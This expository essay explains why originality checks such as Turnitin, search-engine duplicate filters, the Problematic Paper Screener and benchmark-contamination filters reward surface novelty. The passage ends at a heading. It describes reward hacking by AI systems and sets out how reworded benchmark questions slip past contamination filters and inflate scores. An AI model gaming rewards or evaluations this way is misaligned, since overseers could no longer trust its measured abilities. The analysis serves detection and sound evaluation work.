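# Surface Novelty Without Contribution: How Originality Checks Fail

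## What an originality check compares

An originality check is any procedure that compares an item with earlier material and returns a verdict or score on whether the item is new. Universities run such checks on essays, search engines on web pages, patent offices on applications, and AI developers on training data and test questions. Many of these checks measure how far the item differs from the earlier material. That difference, whether in wording, form or measured distance, is surface novelty. An item's contribution is what it lets its users know or do that the earlier material did not. Surface novelty and contribution often occur together, which is why the checks are useful, but a text can differ from everything before it and still contribute nothing.

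In a 2017 test reported in *Using Internet based paraphrasing tools*, Rogerson and McCarthy ran a 153-word paragraph they had already published through two free websites that swap words for synonyms. One rewrite kept 77 of the original words, mostly conjunctions, and the other kept 46. They uploaded all three versions to Turnitin, a service that compares student work with published texts and earlier assignments. Turnitin reported 100% similarity for the original and 0% for each rewrite. The rewrites added no ideas and garbled some of the text. In one of them, "plagiarism" became "counterfeit" and "can have" became "camwood". The test used a single paragraph and an old version of the software, so we can't infer from it how often today's checks fail.

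### The four components

Such a check has four components: a reference pool, a representation, a comparison and a threshold.

The reference pool of earlier material may be a fixed collection, like Turnitin's store of publications and assignments. It may also be the results of a search run at the time of the check or, where a language model does the judging, whatever the model retains from its training. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found all three among current checks for research papers.

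The representation is the form in which the check handles a text. A common one that takes little computation is the set of the text's n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, which web engineers call shingles. *Near-duplicates and shingling*, a textbook chapter on web search, uses the example "a rose is a rose is a rose". Those eight words contain five 4-grams, but the set has only three because two of them occur twice. Another representation is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings should lie close together. A third option is to have a language model split the text into separate claims and look for each one in the pool. Liu and Zhai got roughly seven claims from a paper's title and abstract.

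The comparison turns two representations into a number. N-gram overlap is the share of an item's n-grams that also occur in the pool. With A for the item's n-grams and P for the pool's,

overlap = |A ∩ P| / |A|

Jaccard similarity treats two texts A and B evenly. It divides the number of n-grams they share by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The measure runs from 0, when two documents share no n-grams, to 1, when their sets of n-grams are identical. Broder, Glassman and colleagues used it in the 1990s to group 30 million web documents in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*. They called this similarity syntactic and treated grouping by meaning as a rather different problem.

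Embeddings call for cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, u and v, drawn as arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lengths of the arrows that the lists represent. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every number in one list doesn't change the result, because it depends only on the arrows' directions.

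An originality check can give opposite results depending on how it represents the text. Liu and Zhai had a language model rewrite the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers, with instructions to preserve the content and repeat no phrase of more than four words. The rewrites overlapped with the originals by only 0.22 on average when measured by shared two-word runs, but the cosine similarity of their embeddings was 0.90. The phrase overlap suggests that the text is mostly new, while the embedding similarity correctly suggests that the rewrites are near-copies in content.

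The last step is to compare the number with a threshold to reach a verdict. The textbook chapter suggests a threshold of 0.9 for web pages. If the Jaccard similarity of two pages exceeds that, the search engine drops one from its index. Someone has to choose the threshold, usually before seeing the cases it will apply to.

AutoResearchClaw, a system that runs research projects automatically, contains a word-based check that is simple enough to write out in full. It compares a proposed paper with the five most similar papers in its pool:

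novelty = 1 − max(0.7 × keyword Jaccard + 0.3 × title similarity)

The check ignores any paper whose similarity falls below 0.25. If the closest paper has a keyword Jaccard of 0.5 and a title similarity of 0.4, the combined similarity is 0.35 + 0.12 = 0.47, and the novelty score is 0.53. A new title and different keywords would push the score towards 1 without any change in the research. Scores are also high to begin with. The papers in Liu and Zhai's tests averaged 0.99 against earlier work on their own topics.

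### A worked example

For example, a pool might hold only one sentence: "The city council voted on Tuesday to raise the price of parking in the old town." The sentence has 16 words and therefore 14 trigrams (3-grams), all different.

A copyist swaps four words for synonyms: "The city council decided on Tuesday to increase the cost of parking in the historic town." The copy and the original share four trigrams ("the city council", "on Tuesday to", "of parking in" and "parking in the") out of 24 distinct ones, so their Jaccard similarity is 4/24.

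The string "lantern seven beneath quickly orange the treaty swims of nine gravel hums because spoon under Thursday" consists of 16 random words, and none of its trigrams occurs in the pool.

| Text | Trigrams found in the pool | Jaccard similarity | Share of trigrams that are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 14 of 14 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Synonym-swapped copy | 4 of 14 | 0.17 | 71% |
| Random words | 0 of 14 | 0.00 | 100% |

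The random words score as the most novel of the three, and no text can score higher. A real follow-up report explaining the council's reasons for the increase would probably score lower, because it would have to mention the city council again.

### Why rewording defeats long matches

Suppose a copyist replaces each word independently with probability p. Any one word then survives with probability 1 − p. An n-gram survives only if all n of its words do, and since the replacements are independent, the probabilities multiply:

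probability that an n-gram survives = (1 − p)^n

| Words replaced | 3-gram survives | 5-gram survives | 8-gram survives | 13-gram survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 43% | 25% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 6% | 1% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Geneticists use the same formula for mutations in DNA. Wu and Medvedev (2026), in *The gift of novelty*, apply it in reverse, counting the new runs of letters in a mutated sequence to work out how often single letters changed. They also give the link to Jaccard similarity, which is J = I / (2L − I) for two texts that have L n-grams each and share I of them. With 4-grams and a threshold of 0.9, a copyist who changes about one word in 70 will, on average, fall below the threshold. This is a serious defect in a filter meant to stop people who are trying to get past it, though not in one meant to catch web pages that differ only in a date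 stamp.

The formula plausibly explains the 0% result for the 2017 paragraph. The first website kept about half the words, so about five of the original's 149 five-word runs should survive, and practically none of its 141 thirteen-word runs. Rogerson and McCarthy did not know how Turnitin's algorithm worked, so this explains their result only if the software relied on fairly long runs. A second upload in the same test suggests that it did. The websites left web addresses and strings of numbers in a reference list almost unchanged, and Turnitin reported similarities of 72% and 47% for that list.

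Synonym software tends to swap nouns and verbs and leave words like "of" and "the" alone. Its changes are therefore more spread out than the independent replacements the formula assumes, and they break more trigrams. If every third word changes, no trigram survives, although the formula with p = 1/3 predicts that 30% will. In the parking example, a quarter of the words changed and four trigrams survived, while the formula predicts about six.

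Shorter runs would survive better, but they also turn up by chance in unrelated texts. Broder and colleagues ignored shingles that more than 1,000 documents shared, partly to save computing time and partly because such shingles could make dissimilar pages look alike. Longer runs avoid these false alarms. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) recount in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination* that OpenAI matched runs of 13 words when it screened GPT-3's test questions against the training data. At that length, replacing three words in ten leaves about one run in a hundred intact.

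### Derivative items and meaningless ones

The trigram check gives both the swapped copy and the random words a high score, but the errors differ. The swapped copy is not new, and the check misses this because trigrams do not capture the content it shares with its source. A better representation or an attentive reader could catch the copying. The random words are new, since nothing in the pool resembles them, and even a perfect measure of difference would give them a high score. Their fault is that they mean nothing, which a check can detect only with a separate test of quality, such as whether a sentence makes sense or a program runs.

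*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a high n-gram score reveals about good writing. Twenty-six professional writers read passages of fiction by people and by language models, and rated expressions in them. An expression counted as creative if it made sense on its own, fitted its context and seemed original to the reader. The researchers also scored each expression by how rare its word sequences were in the models' training text, which contained trillions of words and word fragments. About 91% of the ratings for the rarest quarter of expressions were not "creative".

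Much of the 91% is probably ordinary prose that happens to use an uncommon run of words, since the writers marked only about 8% of expressions across the study as out of place in their context. Some of it was odd, though. GPT-5 wrote of prayers said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which scored high on rarity, but the readers rejected it. The score also missed good writing, since about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average rarity, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers". *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for problem-solving and research proposals, where texts with original ideas did not necessarily contain many unique n-grams.

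The score was still useful as one signal among several. In Saakyan and colleagues' data, the odds that a writer would call an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in rarity.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A signal of this strength can get much worse once people or programs aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, quote the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells an example from French-colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat, but rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

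*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, and all of them apply to originality scores:

- Regressional: the score tracks contribution imperfectly, so picking the top scorers favours items that are more different than they are good. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone has the same problem.
- Extremal: at the far end of the scale the link between score and contribution can break altogether, as it does for the random words.
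- Causal: swapping synonyms raises the score but does nothing to produce a contribution.
- Adversarial: a student who only wants to pass can learn how the checker works and write for it.

How much damage optimizing a measure does depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse this mathematically, and the dangerous case they show has a heavy-tailed gap, meaning that very large discrepancies are not especially rare. In that case, optimizing the measure too far can work against the goal. Originality scores look vulnerable to this, since a text with no value can reach the maximum score and takes no effort to write.

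The same problem in machine learning is called reward hacking. Designers train a system to maximise a numerical reward, and the system finds a way to raise it without doing what they wanted. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which could learn to hide things in the wrong cabinets. The robot needs no intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever earns reward. Some evidence suggests that reward-based training makes such behaviour more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model with extra reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%, though this comparison covers only one family of models and one set of tasks. A model rewarded only for trigram novelty could get the maximum score by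 producing random words.

### New relative to what, and when

An originality score has meaning only in relation to the pool of work used for comparison. Liu and Zhai derive three requirements from the principle that a paper is novel only relative to some body of prior work. A paper's score should fall as the pool covers more of its content, rise as the pool becomes less relevant to it, and fall as the pool moves later in time. The sentence about parking could count as new when compared with Monday's papers but would be a duplicate by Thursday. It would look original in any week if the pool were medical abstracts.

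High overlap is therefore more informative than low overlap. Two people seldom write the same 13 words in a row by chance, so a long shared run is good evidence of a common source, even if it is a properly marked quotation. Low overlap can come from a real contribution, but also from a reworded copy, a word-for-word copy of something outside the pool, or a string of random words. It is evidence that the item differs from this pool, on this date and in this representation, but not that the item has value.

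## Spun articles and text-matching software

Spinning software automatically replaces words and phrases to turn one text into many that look different. Spammers began using it in the mid-2000s to fill websites with articles that search engines would not recognise as copies. Students and some researchers later used similar software to hide plagiarism. Spun text is a good test of originality checks because it is derived from an existing text and normally adds nothing to it.

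### How spinning works

A spinning program needs a source text and a synonym dictionary. It looks up the words of the text in the dictionary, turns the ones it finds into slots with several alternatives, and fills each slot with one of them. Plagiarism Today's *A Brief History of Article Spinning* uses the example "The cat walked into the house". The first slot can hold "cat", "feline" or "kitty", the second "walked", "strolled" or "wandered", and the third "house", "home" or "shelter". The number of possible versions is the product of the numbers of alternatives:

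3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Ten such slots give 59,049 versions. A hundred slots, which an article of a few hundred words can easily supply, give about 5 × 10^47. The versions differ less than one might expect from these numbers. Each slot has only three possible words, so in any given slot, at least two of any four versions use the same word. All 27 sentences also report the same event, except where a loose synonym like "shelter" blurs it.

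The dictionaries in real spinning programs were much larger. For *DSpin*, Zhang, Wang and Voelker (2014) bought The Best Spinner, reputedly the most popular spinning program of the time, for $77 and extracted its dictionary. It held about 750,000 synonyms for some 92,000 words and phrases, or roughly eight for each.

The main customers for spinning software were spammers who wanted links. Search engines treat links to a site as a sign of its importance, so a spammer could try to raise a site's ranking by posting articles across the web that linked to it. Search engines could easily spot identical articles and discount their links. Spammers spun articles to get past near-duplicate filters, many of which compared short runs of words, and CopyScape, a service that looks for copies of web pages. The Best Spinner could even check its output with CopyScape before the user posted it, which made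 the originality check a step in producing spun articles.

Spinning also became very cheap. ArticleBot, the first such program to attract wide attention, cost $100 a month for the full package in mid-2005 and a one-time $30 by 2010. Zhang and colleagues found a seller who offered to spin and post 500 articles for $5, at a time when people charged $2 to $8 an hour to rewrite articles by hand.

### Detection by the words that never change

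A spinner replaces only words in its synonym dictionary, so any other word, such as an unusual name, appears unchanged in every version. Zhang and colleagues called these words immutables and built a detector, DSpin, that uses them. It discards the words that the spinner could have replaced and calculates the Jaccard similarity of those that are left. On average, 6% of a page's words remained, or about 30 words in a 500-word article.

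They first tried the idea on a 482-word article about mobile advertising. They spun the article five times under each of 16 combinations of settings and compared several ways of measuring the match. Five unrelated articles served as a control.

| What the method compares | Average match, spun versions | Average match, unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of four words | 21–61% | 20% |
| Parts of speech in each sentence | 21–39% | 20% |
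| Words the spinner cannot change | 75–98% | 28% |
| Words the spinner can change, allowing for synonyms | 77–93% | 59% |

Under the heaviest spinning, comparing four-word runs made versions of one article look about as different as unrelated articles, as the survival formula for n-grams predicts. Comparing immutables kept the two groups far apart under every setting. A 20% match on four-word runs is surprisingly high for unrelated articles, so the gaps in the table are more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

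In a larger test, the researchers took 30 articles from article directories and Google News and spun each one 20 times. DSpin matched all 600 results to their sources. The test favoured DSpin because it had the same dictionary that was used to spin the articles. However, dictionaries changed slowly. Two copies of The Best Spinner's dictionary, downloaded 138 days apart, shared 94% of their words.

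To find spun text on the open web, the team paid a seller on the freelance marketplace Fiverr to post links and noted where they appeared. This led to 797 wikis that spammers were using. The team crawled them daily during December 2012 and collected 1.2 million pages. After removing exact duplicates and pages that were empty, very short, full of links or not in English, it had 427,881 left. DSpin marked 225,070 of these, or 53%, as spun. It marked about 7% of a million articles as spun on GoArticles, a large directory that tried to keep spam out.

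The researchers then inspected pairs of pages from 99 groups in each collection and found no pair that DSpin had wrongly grouped. But 27 of the wiki pairs and 14 of the GoArticles pairs were mostly plain duplicates with a different title or footer, so the totals include some ordinary copying. The inspection also couldn't reveal spun pages that DSpin missed.

Few of the wiki pages can have been useful to readers. Nearly all of them linked to other sites, and the largest campaigns posted hundreds of versions of an article across as many as 228 domains. In one campaign, spammers posted versions of an English article to German and Japanese wikis. Both versions linked to a site about cameras, which linked to adult webcam sites.

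### Tortured phrases in science

Spinning is especially damaging to technical terms. A random forest is a statistical method that combines many decision trees, but a program that replaces the two words separately can produce "arbitrary timberland", which has no technical meaning. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024) explain in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* that such terms have a fixed meaning as a whole, which word-by-word replacement destroys.

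Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) named these expressions in *Tortured phrases*. They found the first ones by chance while reading recent papers, worked out which standard term each had replaced, and used the ones they knew to find more. "Counterfeit consciousness" stood for artificial intelligence, "flag to clamor" for signal to noise, and "innocent Bayes" for naïve Bayes, a classification method.

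In May 2021 they searched for 30 such phrases in Dimensions, a search engine for academic papers. Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches of any journal. Its median time from submission to acceptance had also fallen, from 161 days for the 2018–2020 volumes to 25 days for those of early 2021.

Some of the papers contained plainly stolen material. One, on nursing after heart valve replacement, included a diagram of a water leak detector from an electronics website and a garbled version of the accompanying text. Another strung together reworded abstracts of papers it cited. Where one abstract used "CNN" to mean convolutional neural networks, the rewrite expanded it to "Cable News Network". Another abstract reported 89.97% accuracy in classifying tweets about banking, and the rewrite gave the same figure for the "financial area". The numbers were unchanged, like the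 web addresses and strings of digits in the reference list that Rogerson and McCarthy uploaded to Turnitin.

All of this had passed peer review. The rewriting made the text different from its source, but also less accurate and harder to understand, so it was arguably worse than no contribution at all.

### The Problematic Paper Screener

Cabanac and his colleagues turned their list of phrases, which they call fingerprints, into a public tool, the Problematic Paper Screener. The software searches Dimensions for these fingerprints, collects the papers that match, and publishes a list of them for people to assess (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022, *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*).

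To catch variants of a phrase, some queries search for several words close together, for instance within a window of five words, rather than for a fixed string. Others count a word only if another also occurs in the paper. "Bosom" counts only alongside "breast", because finding both suggests that a program replaced the normal term in some places and not in others.

A single match is weak evidence. According to the Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* page, updated in June 2026, a paper appears on the list if it contains at least five tortured phrases or one obvious case, such as "sign to clamor". Only 3% of the papers with at least one phrase meet that standard. The bar has to be high because an honest author could have written some of the phrases in the Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*. These include "picture recognition" for image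 recognition, which turned up in 7,551 papers, and "monetary development" for economic development, which turned up in 2,852.

The tool listed 1,694 papers in October 2021. Martel and colleagues put the number at 11,945 in October 2023, including 1,278 papers published that year. Cabanac (2025) reported in *Problematic Paper Screener* that nearly 19,000 papers had at least five phrases each by January 2025. These counts don't show how fast the practice spread, because the list of phrases also grew, from 276 in 2021 to more than 7,000 in 2025. People also haven't examined every paper. In October 2021 the tool's detectors had together flagged 2,088 papers, of which users had confirmed 744 as problematic, and the other 1,344 were awaiting assessment.

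Cabanac credits the screener with contributing to more than 1,000 retractions. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (October 2026) reported that IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 papers from three series of conference proceedings over tortured phrases. One retracted paper used "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" to mean smart grids and smart homes.

Publishers would rather catch such papers before they appear. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues (2025) built a version of the screener that doesn't need Dimensions. Regular expressions are patterns that a program can search for in any text, so a publisher can run this detector on its own manuscripts. In a test on articles from the publisher Hindawi, mainly from 2020 to 2022, it flagged 2,455 articles, including 1,948 that the existing screener had also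 flagged.

The team had checked 200 results by the time they presented the work. In 100 cases, both detectors had correctly found listed phrases. Another 48 were false alarms, which the team traced to faulty queries and the way Dimensions indexes text. The remaining 52 were misses, which occurred because the phrase list had problems and the new detector skipped figures, tables and references. A correct result meant only that the article contained the phrases, not that anyone had established plagiarism.

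In July 2025 Springer Nature announced its own tool for checking submissions to its journals and books, built on the screener's public list. The announcement, *Springer Nature expands its portfolio of research integrity tools* (2025), says that a submission will be withdrawn if the tool finds a number of such phrases in it. The company reported several rounds of testing but gave no error rates. Those rates matter more for this tool than for a public list of suspect papers, because a false alarm can lose an author a publication. By mid-2026 many other organisations, including the publishers Wiley, Sage and PLOS, were using the list or the screener, according to the Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

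### Could clumsy translation be the cause?

A researcher who writes in Chinese or French and translates the result badly might also produce strange English terms, in which case screening for such terms would penalize researchers for their language skills. In 2021, Cabanac and colleagues at first counted uncorrected machine translation among the likely sources of the phrases.

They ran a comparison that bears indirectly on whether translation explains the tortured phrases. They gave abstracts to a detector of machine-generated text and counted how many scored at least 0.9 out of 1. In the suspect issues of *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, 81% did, compared with 36% of Chinese abstracts put through Google Translate and 20% of English abstracts translated into Chinese and back. Translation therefore explains some high scores but probably not their concentration in this journal. However, the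 test measured how synthetic the abstracts looked and did not count tortured phrases in translated text.

The team got a better answer from a simpler experiment, feeding the standard terms into Spinbot, a free online spinner, which returned the tortured phrases. It changed "artificial intelligence" to "counterfeit consciousness" on one run and "man-made brainpower" on another. The team also thought skilled scientists were unlikely to use odd names for well-known concepts in their own field, especially when the papers they cited used the normal ones.

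Later papers disagree slightly about whether non-native English could explain any of the phrases. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) rules it out. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) accepts that a small portion may be legitimate usage by non-native writers. The more cautious view seems right for single phrases, given entries like "picture recognition". Five phrases in one paper are much harder to explain innocently, and a reader can settle the matter by finding the original passage.

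### Why fluent rewriting leaves fewer traces

Tortured phrases are older than today's language models. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* describes a case from early 2026 in which a journal had to correct a retraction notice, apparently because someone had overlooked this. Such phrases come from programs that replace words with little regard for context, whereas a language model takes the surrounding words into account. In a paper on machine learning, "forest" is far more likely than "timberland" to follow "random", so a model asked to reword the sentence will usually keep the technical term and change the rest.

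*Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism* (Maiti, Panth and Satapathy, 2025) describes fixed phrase lists as brittle against new wording from advanced models. Martel and colleagues looked for improbable words instead of known phrases, using SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. They hid each word in turn and had the model estimate how likely the actual word was in that position. The method found 87% of the tortured phrases in their test, and 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured. It missed "convoluted neural system" and wrongly flagged "brain tumor", so experts would still have to check the results.

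Maiti and colleagues tried to recover the original wording of spun text. Their system flags improbable phrases, uses embeddings to find the most similar document in a collection, and picks the term in that document that best fits each phrase. On 300 sentence pairs, with the correct source document supplied, it restored the right term 23.67% of the time. SciBERT, working without a source, never did. They are right that an accusation of plagiarism needs a source and not just a suspicious score, but their system is not ready to supply that proof, because it failed more than three times in four even when given the source.

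Both methods start from word choices that look wrong. A fluent paraphrase contains few of these, so both methods are likely to miss it, even if it takes every idea from someone else. The screener has the same limitation, because it detects the odd phrases that crude paraphrasing tools produce, and a copyist with a better tool doesn't produce them. If the number of new papers with tortured phrases falls over the next few years, that won't be evidence that plagiarism has declined.

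Software that matches runs of words does no better with fluent paraphrases. In Liu and Zhai's test, the model had to avoid repeating any phrase of more than four words, so a program that looks for exact runs of five or more words would find no match in a rewrite that followed this rule. Lowering the amount of overlap needed to flag a text would not help, because the overlap would be zero. A commercial checker may do more than match exact runs, so this calculation does not predict its score.

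Comparing embeddings is more promising, since the rewrites in that test stayed close to their originals by that measure. But the source must be in the reference pool, and a person still has to judge whether two similar passages share a source or only a subject. Numbers and names may also help, as the immutables helped DSpin, because a paraphrase of a results section has to keep the results. Someone who copies a method but runs new experiments will report different numbers, which is one reason plagiarism of methods in AI-generated research calls for other kinds of checks.

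### From duplicate text to text without value

Search engines faced the same problem earlier and on a larger scale. As long as they looked for duplicates, spammers could respond by varying the text more. Google's Panda update of February 2011 targeted low-quality content instead, and affected about 12% of search results. It was aimed mainly at content farms, companies that paid people to write large numbers of short, poor articles. Every sentence in those articles could be new, so a duplicate filter would not catch them. Plagiarism Today describes the typical content farm as having poor content, many advertisements and inattentive readers. Spun sites also fitted that description and lost their rankings too. The Penguin update of April 2012, which targeted spam sites directly, affected a further 3.1% of results.

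Plagiarism Today concludes that these updates ended spinning as a way to climb the rankings, and that its remaining users were mostly students trying to get past Turnitin. One of them handed in an essay on George Orwell's *1984* in which "Big Brother is watching you" had become "Enormous Sibling is viewing you". Its writer discloses paid work for Turnitin, and the claim about search is somewhat too strong. The updates may have made spinning much less effective, but many spammers evidently still thought it worth $5. The crawl in which DSpin found 225,070 spun pages took place in December 2012, eight months after Penguin.

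In March 2024, Google added "scaled content abuse" to its spam policies, defining it as producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. The rule applies whether people, software or both produce the pages. Google's examples include AI-generated pages that add no value for users, and material taken from other sites and altered by synonym replacement or translation. A page can count as spam even if its wording matches nothing else on the web. Because the policy bans neither automation nor repetition in itself, Google has to judge what the pages are for and whether they help anyone, which is much harder to measure than overlapping text.

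## Reworded test questions in AI training data

AI developers also look for copied text in the data they use to train their models. They test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks are available on the web, where developers gather much of their training data. A model that has trained on the questions may score well because it has memorized them. Researchers call this problem contamination, and the term covers equivalent questions as well as exact copies.

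A contamination filter is an originality check that compares training texts with a benchmark's test questions, so that the developer can remove the texts that match. A test question reworded enough to avoid a match stays in the training data, and the developer reports the benchmark score as if the question were new to the model.

### What the filters match

Most filters look for long runs of identical words or characters. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) collects the procedures that developers disclosed for nine model releases. Every method they specified compared wording. The matching runs ranged from 10 words or word fragments for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, while OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Google mentioned a check of meaning for Gemini 2.5 but did not describe it.

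A reworded question passes such a filter easily, as the survival formula for n-grams predicts. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day" in the original and "produce 16 eggs each day" in the rewrite. In both, Janet eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so the answer is still $18, but the two versions share no run of ten words. A Chinese translation shares even less with the original, yet a model trained on both languages can still use what it learned from the translation to answer the English question.

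Matching shorter runs of words would cause more false alarms, and matching ten words at a time already treats some different multiple-choice questions as the same. Two different problems in group theory can both end with the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", which is enough for a match. In practice, missed contamination seems to matter more than false alarms. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared four n-gram measures and concluded that developers had underestimated the effect of contamination in many prominent releases, probably because their measures missed cases.

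### Training on the rewrites

Yang and colleagues also tested how much a model could gain from reworded test questions that a filter misses. They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword each question, ran a filter on the result, and asked for another version if the filter caught it. They then trained small open models on the rewrites and tested them on the original questions.

| Benchmark | Model, 13 billion parameters | Score before | Score after training on rewrites |
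|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | Llama 2 | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | CodeLlama | 36.0% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama 2 | 28.7% | 95.3% |

GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval at the time. Training on translations gave less consistent results. Llama 2 reached 80.9% on MMLU after training on Chinese versions of the questions, but CodeLlama reached only 48.2% on HumanEval after training on solutions in C.

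The MMLU experiment was a deliberate attempt to cheat. The models trained on the whole reworded test 16 times, which would not happen by accident. Their scores show that rewording leaves the useful part of a test question intact, but they are little evidence of how much ordinary training data inflates a score.

### A filter that compares meaning

Yang and colleagues built a two-step filter to detect reworded test questions in training data. It first uses embeddings to find the training texts closest to each test question, then uses a language model to check whether any of those texts contain the same problem.

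The embedding search reduces the number of comparisons the language model has to make. HumanEval has 164 questions, so comparing each one with every text in a corpus of 500,000 would take 82 million comparisons. Comparing each question with only its closest text takes 164. Using the language model removes the need for a fixed similarity threshold, which is hard to choose because subjects differ. In MMLU, a threshold of 0.8 works for abstract algebra but misses reworded sociology questions, while a threshold of 0.4 flags many unrelated algebra questions.

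The researchers tried several filters on 200 pairs of questions from three MMLU subjects. Half the pairs were a question and its rewrite, and half were random. They scored each filter by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of rewrites the filter found with the share of flagged pairs that were rewrites. Matching ten-word runs scored 0 on both English rewrites and Chinese translations. Embeddings from a mainly English model scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on the English rewrites but below 0.2 on the Chinese translations. The two-step filter scored at least 0.94 in every test.

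The researchers then ran their detector on public training data. It found rewrites of 18.9% of HumanEval's questions in a sample of The Stack, a large collection of code, 8.5% in a sample of RedPajama, a general training corpus, and 12.8% in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises written by an OpenAI model. For MMLU, the overlap was only about 0.5% in each of two datasets. The MATH benchmark's test questions also overlapped with its own training set. For example, one test question asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training question asks how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

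These matches don't prove that anyone copied the benchmarks. One HumanEval task is to add up the numbers from 1 to n, which any programming teacher might set as an exercise.

### Semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues searched more data and looked for a broader kind of match. They count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the problem in the text is enough to solve the test question. This includes reworded questions and more general problems with the same solution. The researchers call the presence of such texts in training data "soft contamination".

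The researchers used Olmo 3, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data. They searched a random 1% of the text from the model's main training and all of the data from its later fine-tuning, about 260 gigabytes in total. They computed embeddings for this text and for the questions of four benchmarks. For two of these, MBPP (short Python tasks) and CodeForces (programming competition problems), they took the closest matches from each of five training datasets, typically 100 per question. Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled the pairs, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the ones Flash had marked as duplicates. The researchers also labelled 190 examples by hand to check Flash's labels.

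Every MBPP question had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The search found nothing that resembled MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries with two suspects each. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test in data that the Olmo team had used for reinforcement learning. This was an ordinary filtering failure, which the team has since fixed.

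Spiesberger and colleagues treat their figures for MBPP and CodeForces as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the corpus and Gemini 3 Flash missed some duplicates. In the hand-labelled sample, it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. But false alarms push the figures up. A clean question counts as contaminated if even one of its 100 candidates is wrongly labelled a duplicate, so a 1% error rate would affect 63% of clean questions (1 − 0.99^100). The recheck should have removed many false alarms, but the hand-labelled sample had only about 20 pairs of each kind, too few to rule out a 1% error rate.

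This matters little for MBPP, where the single closest text was already a duplicate for about 90% of the questions. For CodeForces, that share was 28.4%, so the 75.9% figure is less certain.

Of the pairs confirmed as duplicates, 63% for CodeForces and 43% for MBPP were different problems that the same algorithm solves. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate in the training data is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. A programmer who knows the standard method for the second problem can solve the first by counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, but has to notice the connection. Same-language paraphrases, the kind that Yang and colleagues studied, made up only 10% of the CodeForces pairs and 19% of the MBPP pairs.

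When the researchers reproduced published filters and ran them on the confirmed pairs, the filters removed very few.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (runs of 13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 (strings of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

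The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, so most of the remaining pairs were the kind that filters miss. A filter that matches wording also cannot recognise when two different problems are solved by the same algorithm.

### What a model gains from duplicates

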